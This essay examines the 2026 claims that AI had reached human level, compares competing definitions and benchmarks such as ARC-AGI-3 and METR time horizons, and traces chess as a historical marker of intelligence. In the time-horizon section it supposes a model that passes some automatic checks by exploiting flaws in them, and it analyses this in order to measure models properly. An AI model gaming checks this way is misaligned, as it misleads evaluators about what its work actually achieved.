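In 2026 several prominent people said that AI had already reached human level. If they are right, anyone who expects an intelligence explosion to start at that level can check for one now instead of predicting it. But they used very different standards for human level, and two of the most widely reported claims did not state one.

### The claims of 2026

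In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, how long it would take before AI could do his job. Keegan, in *Jensen Huang*, quotes Fridman as saying the AI would have to "start, grow, and run a successful technology company". Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, reports that the company had to be worth $1 billion and that Fridman suggested it would take five to 20 years. Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." He then pointed out that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable. Later in the conversation he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

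Fridman's test is too hard to be a human baseline, because almost no adult has started a billion-dollar company. It is also too easy, because on Huang's reading a system could pass with one fashionable app that was worthless a few months later, without needing most of the skills that people have.

Huang repeated the claim on 6 September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. He wrote on X that AGI had arrived, and mentioned that Astra had been trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) adds that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the same day. TechSpot wrote that both of Huang's declarations sounded like attempts to sell more chips. Huang's commercial interest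 doesn't make his claim false, but it is a good reason to ask what the claim means.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more tentative. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He added that OpenAI had once expected everyone to recognise a single moment as the arrival of AGI, but that this had not happened because people have their own definitions.

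Taken literally, Brockman's claim is about how people use a word, so a survey could test it without examining any model. He came closer to a definition when he said the real question was whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs. He considered it a detail whether the system keeps its memories inside the network or in notes it writes for itself. OpenAI's charter has a much more demanding definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but neither Brockman's statement nor Huang's in September referred to it or to any other test.

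### The academic argument

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig made a more careful version of the claim in 2023. Their Noema essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compares the language models of the time to ENIAC, a 1945 electronic computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but could be programmed for many kinds of calculation. Agüera y Arcas told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that generality and level of intelligence are independent. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else, whereas the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate.

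This argument supports the claim that existing AI is general, but it does not address whether that AI performs at human level. A machine could attempt every task people do and be worse than everyone at all of them. It would be general in the essay's sense, but of little use to a laboratory that wanted to replace its researchers.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) went further in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, and argued that current language models match people. The four authors work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego. As Johnson explains in an article for the university, they require breadth (ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each). They sort the evidence into three tiers.

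- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a test at the same university in March 2025, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
- The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several domains, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

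Chen and his colleagues say that the leading models have reached the first two tiers. They don't think the third is necessary, because very few people would reach it.

Most of their replies to objections point to people who have the supposed defect and are obviously intelligent. They answer the objection that language models invent facts by noting that people have false memories and biases. They answer the objection that the models have no body with the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could barely move and communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Chen complains of a common belief that AGI must know everything and solve every problem, when "no individual human can do that".

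Some proposed tests for AGI require more than most people can do. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested five tasks, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs and translating mathematical proofs into symbolic form. Few people could do all three. Tests that look modest can have the same problem. Kahn describes a framework, published by Google DeepMind in March 2026, that divides cognition into ten faculties and suggests that an AGI should at least match the median adult in all of them. About half of adults are below the median in any one faculty, so if the ten were independent, only one adult in 1,024 would pass (0.5¹⁰). People who are good at one faculty tend to be good at others, so the true share must be larger, but most adults would still fail.

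This is a strong argument against demanding perfection, but it is less convincing on the question of whether machines could take over AI research. A scientist who is bad at statistics can consult a colleague who is good at it, whereas copies of one model all have the same weaknesses. If the model cannot learn from last month's failed experiments, a million copies of it cannot either. Developers can reduce the problem by combining different models or adding tools, but then the research team should be compared with the whole collection of software.

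Davis's warning that exams don't test the abilities all human candidates are assumed to have also applies to the expert tier. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made the same point in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* when she said that a machine may be unable to do what a person with a similar score can do. A gold medal in a mathematical olympiad is therefore better evidence of a teenager's general ability than of a model's.

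*Turing cycles (2026)*, a reply to the *Nature* comment, objects that Chen and his colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the terms meant the same thing. Many people use "AGI" to mean a system that can replace human workers, and the *Nature* argument was not meant to show that such a system exists. According to Johnson, Chen and his colleagues regard speed, efficiency and profitability as possible products of general intelligence, not part of it, and hold that autonomy doesn't make a system more intelligent.

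### Levels of AGI

Two published scales help state the claim more precisely. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023), a position paper from Google DeepMind, proposed the first, which rates a system on both generality and performance. A general system can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and its level is the minimum performance it achieves on most of them. Above the lowest level, the scale compares a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, such as people fluent in English when the task is English writing.

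| Level | Performance required | Narrow system at this level | Definition of AGI that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early program that followed simple rules | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | Shane Legg |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | |
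| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | OpenAI's charter |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish, a chess program | |

Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who helped popularise the term, describes AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. In the table, his definition is one level above Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's and two levels below OpenAI's. Someone who announces "AGI" without defining it could therefore mean a machine that beats an untrained person or one that beats 99% of professionals.

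In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging, a level below Competent. These models were Competent at short essays and simple programming, but not at most tasks. No general system had reached the Competent level, which Morris and colleagues considered the best match for most earlier ideas of AGI.

Individual people can also rate poorly on the scale. A good lawyer who speaks one language and has never programmed is well above the 50th percentile of lawyers, but far below the 50th percentile of programmers, translators or chemists at their own work. If the list of tasks consisted mostly of professional skills, neither she nor anyone else would qualify as Competent, but she would pass easily if it consisted mostly of things that all adults do, such as following a conversation or planning a trip. The rating depends heavily on the list, and Scientific American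 points out that the paper does not provide one. The paper also doesn't specify how many tasks make a system general, or how to measure the human skill levels. Morris called the choice of tasks "an active area of research".

### A score for ten abilities

The second scale, from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), specifies many of the details that *Levels of AGI* leaves open. It defines AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of ten broad abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from about a century of statistical work on human test results. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI. Each broad ability consists of narrower ones that a tester can check with specific tasks. For example, the tests of on-the-spot reasoning cover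 deduction, induction, planning, understanding what other people believe, and working out an unstated rule from feedback.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
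| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, a gain made in a little under two and a half years. That rate is no guide to when a model will reach 100, because GPT-5 did not improve on GPT-4 in long-term memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. Those three abilities account for 23 of the 43 points that GPT-5 still lacked.

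The total also understates how serious the zero is. A model with no long-term memory storage could in principle still score 90%. But the tests in this category measure whether a system can remember the gist of a story, retain a procedure it has learned, or keep applying a user's correction without a reminder. A researcher who could do none of these would have to relearn the project every morning. If the ten scores are combined in a geometric average, both models get zero.

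Written notes could partly solve this problem, and Brockman told Stratechery that they had worked far better than anyone at OpenAI expected. Whether a model with notes has the ability or only a substitute for it depends on the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues designed their tests to find the underlying abilities, because a system can sometimes pass a general task through what they call "compensatory strategies". Brockman would accept the use of notes, which seems the better approach for forecasting AI research, since an experiment gives the same results whether the researcher remembers the last one or looks it up. But the notes have to work over months and for much more material than a model can read at once.

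Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated the complaint that no individual passes every test. They restricted the list to abilities that well-educated people frequently have, and excluded the combined knowledge of all such people. This standard is much fairer to machines than the charter's, but some intelligent adults would still not meet it. A deaf adult, for instance, could lose most of the ten points for auditory processing, and nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. A score a little below 100% is therefore only weak evidence that a machine lacks it, while a score of 57% with a zero for retaining what it learns is much stronger evidence.

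That score is for GPT-5, though, and is weak evidence about Astra, which came out a year later. In August 2026, the official web page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave figures only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. They also warn that the score does not directly predict automation, because it measures human-level AI and not what they call economy-level AI.

### Astra and the proposed tests

A few days after Huang's second claim, the AGI Society, which publishes research on general AI, compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed. Its paper *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

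Astra scored very highly on some tests in the comparison, with 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and up to 99.9% on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI reported lower scores for work with ordinary software: 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages do not show how far Astra was from human level, because that depends on what people would score on the same tasks.

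Many of the older tests had no direct result, so the AGI Society had to rely on results from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. The society also warned against crediting one system with the achievements of another. At about the time of the AGI claims, OpenAI had announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it.

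The distinction matters more for deciding whether Astra is AGI than for estimating the date of an intelligence explosion, which depends on what all of a laboratory's systems can do together. Someone who looked only at the public model in September 2026 would have underestimated the abilities available inside the company.

ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, did not accept the result as proof. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it calls the result a major milestone but adds that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, and as efficiently. The benchmark's puzzles have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. ARC Prize was still considering how to test for open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, the abilities an intelligence explosion would need.

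According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Marcus has a written standard of his own, which he set with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. They chose ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality.

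Forrester, a research firm, accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which uses a well-educated adult as its baseline, but in this dispute he referred to the ten tasks, several of which Forrester considered closer to superintelligence. The criticism is fair if Marcus treats failure at the ten tasks as proof that a machine is below human level, since an ordinary adult would fail some of them too. Huang would still need a definition and evidence that Astra meets it, even if the criticism is fair.

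Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI research, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet, and should learn from far less text than people do. Goertzel, who proposed the robot college student test, had been using Astra and found that it did only things he could have done himself, though faster. He also thought it lacked a creative spark. Astra's speed would not make it more intelligent than Goertzel under Chalmers's rule that speed does not raise a machine's level. But a tool that does a leading researcher's tasks faster can still speed up his research, and this matters more than the tool's level on the view that the explosion starts with AI research.

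### How long a task AI can finish

In an interview with TRT World some time before the claims of 2026, Bostrom said that the leading systems were already general but could not fully replace human workers, because they struggled with physical work and long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has developed a way to measure the second weakness. It records how long skilled people take to do each of a set of tasks, then estimates the task length, in human time, at which a model succeeds half the time. This is the model's 50% time horizon.

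This measure suits the question of AI research better than a general score does, because research projects take weeks or months. But a model with a horizon of eight hours fails half of the tasks of that length, so the horizon doesn't show that it can replace someone for a working day. If a project required five such tasks in a row, each with an independent 50% chance of success, and nobody corrected the errors, the model would finish the project about once in 32 attempts. A person who checked each step could raise the success rate considerably, but that person's time would limit how many projects the model could do.

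The result also depends on how evaluators treat cheating. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of a certain length. It solves 50 properly and passes the automatic check on another 15 by exploiting a flaw in the check. Its success rate is 65% if evaluators count those 15 as successes, 50% if they count them as failures and 59% if they discard them. Its 50% horizon is exactly the length of these tasks if the 15 count as failures, and longer otherwise. For a forecast of AI research, counting them as failures makes most sense, because a laboratory gains nothing from an experiment that only appears to have worked.

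### The same model under different definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests one version of the claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test this version against several kinds of definition, grouped by what they measure.

| What the definition measures | Do current systems qualify? |
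|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Level on a scale such as *Levels of AGI* | No |
| Profile of human mental abilities | No |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | No |
| Replacement of human labour | Undecided without evidence from jobs |
| Nothing, because the term is not a useful measure | The question has no yes-or-no answer |

The claim held only under definitions that counted "many tasks" as enough. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and scored them himself, and nobody else had repeated the exercise, so the table is more an illustration than a finding. The evidence also predates Astra, whose results on ARC-AGI-3 could change the verdict on learning efficiency. People who agreed on the facts about a model would still disagree about whether it is human-level, because a definition that requires memory and one that ignores it can give opposite answers.

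Companies can also choose a definition to suit a contract. Kahn describes a reported clause in OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft that defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. A highly capable system that lost money would not have qualified. Bostrom joked to TRT World that, for practical purposes, AGI was the level at which OpenAI chose to end its obligations to Microsoft.

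He also explained that these differences hardly mattered when AGI was very far off but had become important, because "when you get closer to the surface, details of the terrain come into view". Suppose that machines meet the loosest reasonable definition five years before the strictest. The choice between them changes a 50-year forecast by a tenth, but for someone who expects AGI in about five years, it can determine whether AGI is already here.

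### If the claim is true

The runaway improvement that Good described had not followed these claims by early October 2026. If human-level AI does exist, the main possible explanations are that the claimed level is not the threshold at which the explosion starts, that the explosion is slow, or that the theory predicting it is wrong.

The first explanation fits the claims best. In Chalmers's argument, the recursion begins only when a machine exceeds the most intelligent human. On the view that the explosion starts with AI research, a machine has to work for long periods without help and be cheap enough for a laboratory to run many copies. Chen and his colleagues deliberately left autonomy, speed and efficiency out of their definition, so they could be right about general intelligence even if AI has reached neither threshold.

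How much the lack of an explosion counts against the theory depends on the speed the theory predicts. Bostrom's fast takeoff lasts days at most, so if *Nature*'s contributors were right in February that AI had reached his baseline of a representative adult, a fast takeoff from that level did not happen. His moderate takeoff can last years and his slow one decades, so eight months is too short to rule out either. If an explosion were equally likely to start at any time in the 30 years after human equivalence, the probability of seeing none in the first eight months would be about 98%. If AGI arrived in 2023, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued, the probability of seeing none in the three years since would still be about 90%.

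People could also delay an intelligence explosion by choosing to hold back, which Chalmers allowed for by adding "absent defeaters" to each premise. This might begin with calls for voluntary slowdowns, such as the one from OpenAI's chief scientist. If laboratories followed it, slow progress afterwards would be weak evidence of what their machines could have done.

The third explanation, that the theory is wrong, needs more evidence than the claims of 2026 provide. The arrival of AGI without dramatic change would count against the singularity only if "AGI" meant the same thing in the announcements and in the theory. Huang's standard of a billion-dollar company, Brockman's blurry threshold, and the breadth and depth that Chen and his colleagues require all differ from the machine in Good's argument, which was far better than everyone at everything. Showing that the theory is wrong would require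 machines that can already do nearly all the work of AI research, and progress that still fails to accelerate.

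## Whether skill at one hard task shows human equivalence: chess and later tests

Some claims that AGI has arrived rest on high scores on difficult tests. For decades, many AI researchers reasoned similarly about chess, expecting that a machine able to beat the best human players would be close to human intelligence in general. The computer that beat the world champion in 1997 could do nothing except play chess.

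### Why chess looked like a good marker

In 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, wrote a lecture with four predictions for the next ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the list. They predicted that a computer would become world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, that a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem, that a computer would write music critics considered beautiful, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. Simon, who delivered the lecture, added without giving a date that "in a visible future" machines would handle all the kinds of problems to which people had applied their minds.

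The prediction about chess had the clearest test because a chess match has a score, whereas critics can argue about whether a theorem is important or a piece of music is beautiful. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon had already considered how a computer might play. According to *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011), Shannon thought the question mattered because most people believed that chess required thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to accept that machines could think or to narrow their idea of thinking.

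Chess also seemed to resemble the problems computers could not yet handle. Simon and Newell distinguished well-structured problems, which a known calculation can solve, from ill-structured ones, such as drafting a sick-leave policy. Chess has exact rules, but in 1957 nobody had a practical calculation that produced good moves, so programmers relied on heuristics, or rules of thumb that usually work. Simon and Newell thought people solved ill-structured problems in much the same way. If they were right, a champion chess program would use methods that also worked in business or science.

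In 1958, Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem "to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". MIRI quotes this remark and their caution, later in the paper, that a trick as different from human thought as a wheel is from a leg might produce excellent chess but explain nothing about the mind. The three saw no sign of such a trick. As late as 1976, Good wrote that a program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace of" machine ultraintelligence.

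Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes a related guess from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter did not expect that a program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could beat everyone would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

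### What chess skill indicates about a person

Among people, better chess players tend to reason a little better. *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants and found a correlation of 0.24 between chess skill and fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation was 0.32 among young players but 0.11 among adults, and 0.32 among unranked players but 0.14 among ranked ones. In 2018, Burgoyne and colleagues published a correction that adjusted for studies with several measures of performance from the same people, so the original figures are best treated as approximate.

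A correlation of 0.24 is too weak to support much of a conclusion about any one player. Someone who plays two standard deviations better than average would be expected to reason only about half a standard deviation better than other players, or roughly 7 IQ points. The correlation among ranked players would reduce that to about 4 points. These figures may be too low, because a study of only strong players has less variation. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* reports that chess players' overall mental ability is half a standard deviation higher than that of non-players, which puts the average player above about 69% of non-players. Part of this difference probably arises because clever people are more likely to take up the game.

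The larger mistake was to assume that this relationship also held for machines. People use the same brain for chess and everything else, so a better memory, for example, may help with both. But an engineer can build a machine that has only what chess requires, so a machine's skill at chess doesn't show that it can do other things.

### How a program chooses a move

A chess program looks ahead by listing its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those, and so on. The possible sequences form a tree that soon becomes too large to search completely. Ensmenger gives averages of 38 legal moves per turn and 84 half-moves (turns by one player) per game, which makes 38⁸⁴, or more than 10¹³⁰, possible sequences. He estimates that there are about 10⁷⁵ atoms in the universe and that about 10¹⁸ seconds have passed since the Big Bang. If every atom were a computer that had examined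 200 million positions a second for all that time, together they would have examined only about 10¹⁰¹ positions.

The program therefore stops after a certain number of half-moves and scores each position it has reached with a formula called the evaluation function. A simple one counts 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, and subtracts the opponent's total. Programmers usually add points for well-placed pieces.

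The program then works backwards from these scores. If high scores favour White, it assumes that White will choose the move with the highest score and Black the move with the lowest. This procedure, called minimax, gives a score to every move available in the current position, and the program plays the best one.

Stopping a search early can cause mistakes. Suppose White's queen can take a pawn. A program that stops after that capture counts a gain of one point. If it searched one half-move further, it might find that Black can take the queen, for an overall loss of eight points. Programmers call this the horizon effect, and they reduce it by making the program search further in positions where pieces are still being exchanged.

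Alpha-beta pruning lets the program skip most of the tree without changing its choice. Suppose it has already found that move A guarantees White a score of at least +3. It then finds that Black has a reply to move B that holds White to −1. Black may have an even better reply, but B is already worse than A, so the program can ignore the other replies to B.

The saving is enormous. If every position has 35 legal moves, a full search of eight half-moves visits

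$$35 + 35^2 + \dots + 35^8 \approx 2.3 \times 10^{12}$$

positions, or about 2.3 trillion. If the program always happens to look at the best move first, alpha-beta pruning has to score only

$$35^4 + 35^4 - 1 \approx 3 \times 10^6$$

final positions, or about three million. To confirm that its best move is good, the program has to check every reply by the opponent, but it needs only one good answer to each. It can therefore ignore nearly all the alternatives at every second level, which halves the exponent. The effect is the same as having about six legal moves per position instead of 35 (√35 ≈ 5.9). The Computer History Museum gives a similar figure for real programs, a reduction from 38 moves to six and sometimes to three.

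This kind of search depends on features of chess that most problems lack. In a passage quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, John McCarthy observed that chess programs rely on the limited effective branching of the game's tree. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy has no list of 35 legal options or formula that scores the results. Search turned out to be the wheel that Newell, Shaw and Simon had worried about. It worked extremely well on chess but not on the ill-structured problems that had made chess seem important.

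Shannon expected exhaustive search, which he called Type A, to be slow and weak. He preferred Type B, in which the program would examine only a few promising moves, as strong players do. If he had been right about Type A, chess would have been a better marker of general ability, because selecting promising moves seemed to require something like human judgement. But Type A programs were easy to write, and they became stronger as computers got faster. After one of them won the first computer chess championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned Type B.

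### Deep Blue's victory

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997, forty years after Simon's lecture. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata estimated that the machine examined about 18 billion positions in the three minutes it had for an average move, or 100 million a second. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who wrote the other half of the article, gave a figure of 200 million. Even at the higher speed, the full search of 2.3 trillion positions would take more than three hours, while a search of three million would take less than a fiftieth of a second.

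Simon and Munakata estimated that pruning and other selective methods left Deep Blue with four or five moves to consider at each half-move. With four, it could look 17 half-moves ahead by examining 18 billion positions, since 4¹⁷ is about 17 billion. This agrees with Ensmenger's figure of 17 to 18 for its average depth. If it had to consider all 35 moves, it could look fewer than seven half-moves ahead with the same number of positions.

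Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue in 1996. The engineers then doubled its speed, but with four moves to consider at each step, that let it search only half of one player's move further ahead. Simon and Munakata thought that most of the improvement came instead from better chess knowledge. For example, the new version could value a bishop differently depending on where the pawns stood.

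The Computer History Museum argues instead that Deep Blue won mainly because it was faster, and that its software techniques were mostly about twenty years old. Both accounts could be correct, since one covers a single year and the other two decades. The disagreement matters little for human equivalence, because neither knowing how much a bishop is worth nor having a chip designed to generate chess moves is useful outside chess.

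After the 1996 match, Davis pointed out that Deep Blue could not answer whether a bishop on a black square would ever be on a white one. The answer is no, because bishops move diagonally. Deep Blue's designers did not claim that it was intelligent. According to the Computer History Museum, they said that if the building caught fire, Kasparov would have the sense to run out, while the machine would stay where it was.

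Davis nevertheless thought that Hofstadter had been right in a deeper sense. In his view, Kasparov won in 1996 because he could step back from the game, find the machine's weaknesses and exploit them, and Deep Blue could do nothing similar. Deep Blue's victory a year later showed that a machine could win a match without this ability, although Seirawan thought Kasparov had prepared badly and had not understood the machine's weaknesses.

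Hofstadter was unimpressed by the victory. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes his response, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" He wanted AI to explain how people think, and Deep Blue had revealed nothing about how Kasparov understood a chessboard. This is a serious objection to computer chess as a science of the mind, but it matters less to a forecast of the singularity, because a machine that designed better AI could start an intelligence explosion even if its methods were completely unlike human thought. Deep Blue's weakness as evidence is that its abilities were so narrow.

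### What AlphaZero changed

Researchers often called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use to study inheritance. McCarthy complained that chess programs were "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". In the Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*, he compares chess program competitions to fruit fly races organised by geneticists who breed their flies to win. After 1997 he wanted tournaments with strict limits on computing power, so that programmers would have to find better ideas.

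One idea was to let the machine learn its own evaluation function. In *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991), Robert Levinson described Morph, a program that learned from its own games how much various patterns of pieces were worth. It looked only one half-move ahead. In the same paper, Feng-hsiung Hsu, a designer of Deep Blue, reported that advice from chess experts could be harmful. Strong players had made several rounds of changes to an earlier machine's evaluation function without improving it significantly, and some of these rounds had made the machine play worse.

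DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) made learned evaluation far more successful. It started with only the rules and played millions of games against itself. From these games, a neural network learned to estimate who was likely to win from any position and which moves were worth examining. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional program, and beat it in a match. Each of AlphaZero's evaluations took much more calculation, so the two programs differed far less in total computing than in positions examined. Still, AlphaZero's selective search was close to what Shannon had meant by Type B.

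AlphaZero was also more general than Deep Blue, because it used the same learning method to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. DeepMind still had to train a separate network for each game. AlphaZero could practise against itself so many times because all three games have fixed, exact rules and end with a definite result. AI research doesn't allow this kind of practice, because a project can take months and researchers may disagree about whether it succeeded.

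### Why a chess rating cannot date an intelligence explosion

Chess skill is not self-amplifying in the sense Chalmers required, because getting better at chess does not make a player better at building machines. Neither a chess program rated 500 nor one rated 3,500 can write a learning algorithm or design a chip. Chess programs' ratings could rise for another century with people still doing all the work of improving them.

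AlphaZero shows that a machine can improve itself from beginner to far above human level in hours, within one field, without causing an intelligence explosion. Each version played the games that trained the next, and it overtook Stockfish after about four hours of training. Each improvement produced better practice games but did not change the learning method, the network size or the chips, which engineers had chosen, and AlphaZero's rating levelled off.

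Research on chess did help the rest of AI, because researchers applied its methods elsewhere. David Wilkins, another contributor to the 1991 paper, credited chess with several search methods that had spread this way. Jonathan Schaeffer, who also contributed, doubted whether the results justified the effort. He complained that programmers would rather make part of a program 10% faster than spend years on one that could learn, because extra speed reliably won games. If Wilkins was right, a forecaster might count chess as a small contribution to AI research, but a program's rating would not show how large that contribution was.

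### How long programs took to cross the human range

Chess provides better evidence about how long machines take to progress from weak human performance to the strongest. AI Impacts estimated that going from beginner level to clearly superhuman play took about half a century. According to the Computer History Museum, MIT students had written a program by 1962 that could play competently against amateurs. In 1976, Chess 4.5 became the first program to win a human tournament. Levinson and his colleagues wrote in 1991 that programs had reached grandmaster strength, and in 1997 a program beat the world champion. A forecaster who used a competent amateur as the human baseline would have dated "human-level chess" 35 years earlier than one who used the champion.

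Human skill at chess varies very widely. According to Burgoyne and colleagues, beginners usually have ratings below 800 and experts above 2,000, while Kasparov's was about 2,800. A difference of 2,000 points corresponds to odds of about 100,000 to one in favour of the stronger player.

Better hardware moves a program through this range slowly. If computers double in speed every two years and the program has four moves to consider at each step, it can look one half-move further ahead every four years. Forty years of doublings make the computer a million times faster but add only ten half-moves. Play improved steadily enough for people to notice, but the date of the final victory was still hard to predict. Simon and Newell predicted it would take ten years, and it took forty. In 1991 Schaeffer erred in the other direction when he wrote that conventional methods would be inadequate to beat the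 champion in a match "for a long time to come". His colleague Tony Marsland allowed 25 years for a machine to win a 12-game match. Deep Blue won a six-game match after six years. Seirawan, who knew both chess and the players, had expected Kasparov to win easily.

Chess programs took decades to pass through the human range of skill. A common argument for a fast takeoff is that AI will pass through the human range almost before anyone notices, because the difference between an ordinary person and a genius is tiny compared with the difference between a person and a mouse. However, people did all the research during the decades of progress in chess. If machines did that research faster, the same progress could take much less time. AlphaZero's four hours of training are a poor estimate of how much less, because they leave out the sixty years of earlier research on computer chess and machine learning.

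### Later tests that machines passed unexpectedly

After chess, people proposed other tasks as better signs of general intelligence. Wilkins argued in 1991 that Go was a better subject than chess for AI research. Exhaustive search is much less effective in Go because players have so many legal moves. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the leading player Lee Sedol, but like Deep Blue, it could play only one game.

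A MIRI article gives self-driving cars as another example. It says that an AI scientist in the 1960s might well have taken a car as capable as Google's as a sign of AGI, because a car has to act quickly in an unpredictable world. But Google's engineers made the problem easier by mapping almost every road and car park in the country in great detail before they built the car. A test of this kind is informative only if developing general ability is the quickest way to pass it, and people have been poor at judging whether there is a quicker way.

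ARC-AGI-3 was designed to prevent such shortcuts. Its puzzles are small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. Humans can solve all of them. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was about 0.5%. On one day in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one setup and 99.9% with another.

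The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text and images available to the model as it works. In a long game, a model has to keep what it has learned about the rules and discard what it no longer needs. The gap suggests that Astra failed with the standard harness more because it lost track of information than because it couldn't work out the rules.

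Which score to use depends on the question. ARC Prize compares models using the standard harness so that they all have the same help. A forecaster estimating what OpenAI could do with Astra internally should give more weight to the 99.9%, because the company can use whatever software it likes. People who take the test also have some of the abilities this software provides, such as memory, and are allowed to use them.

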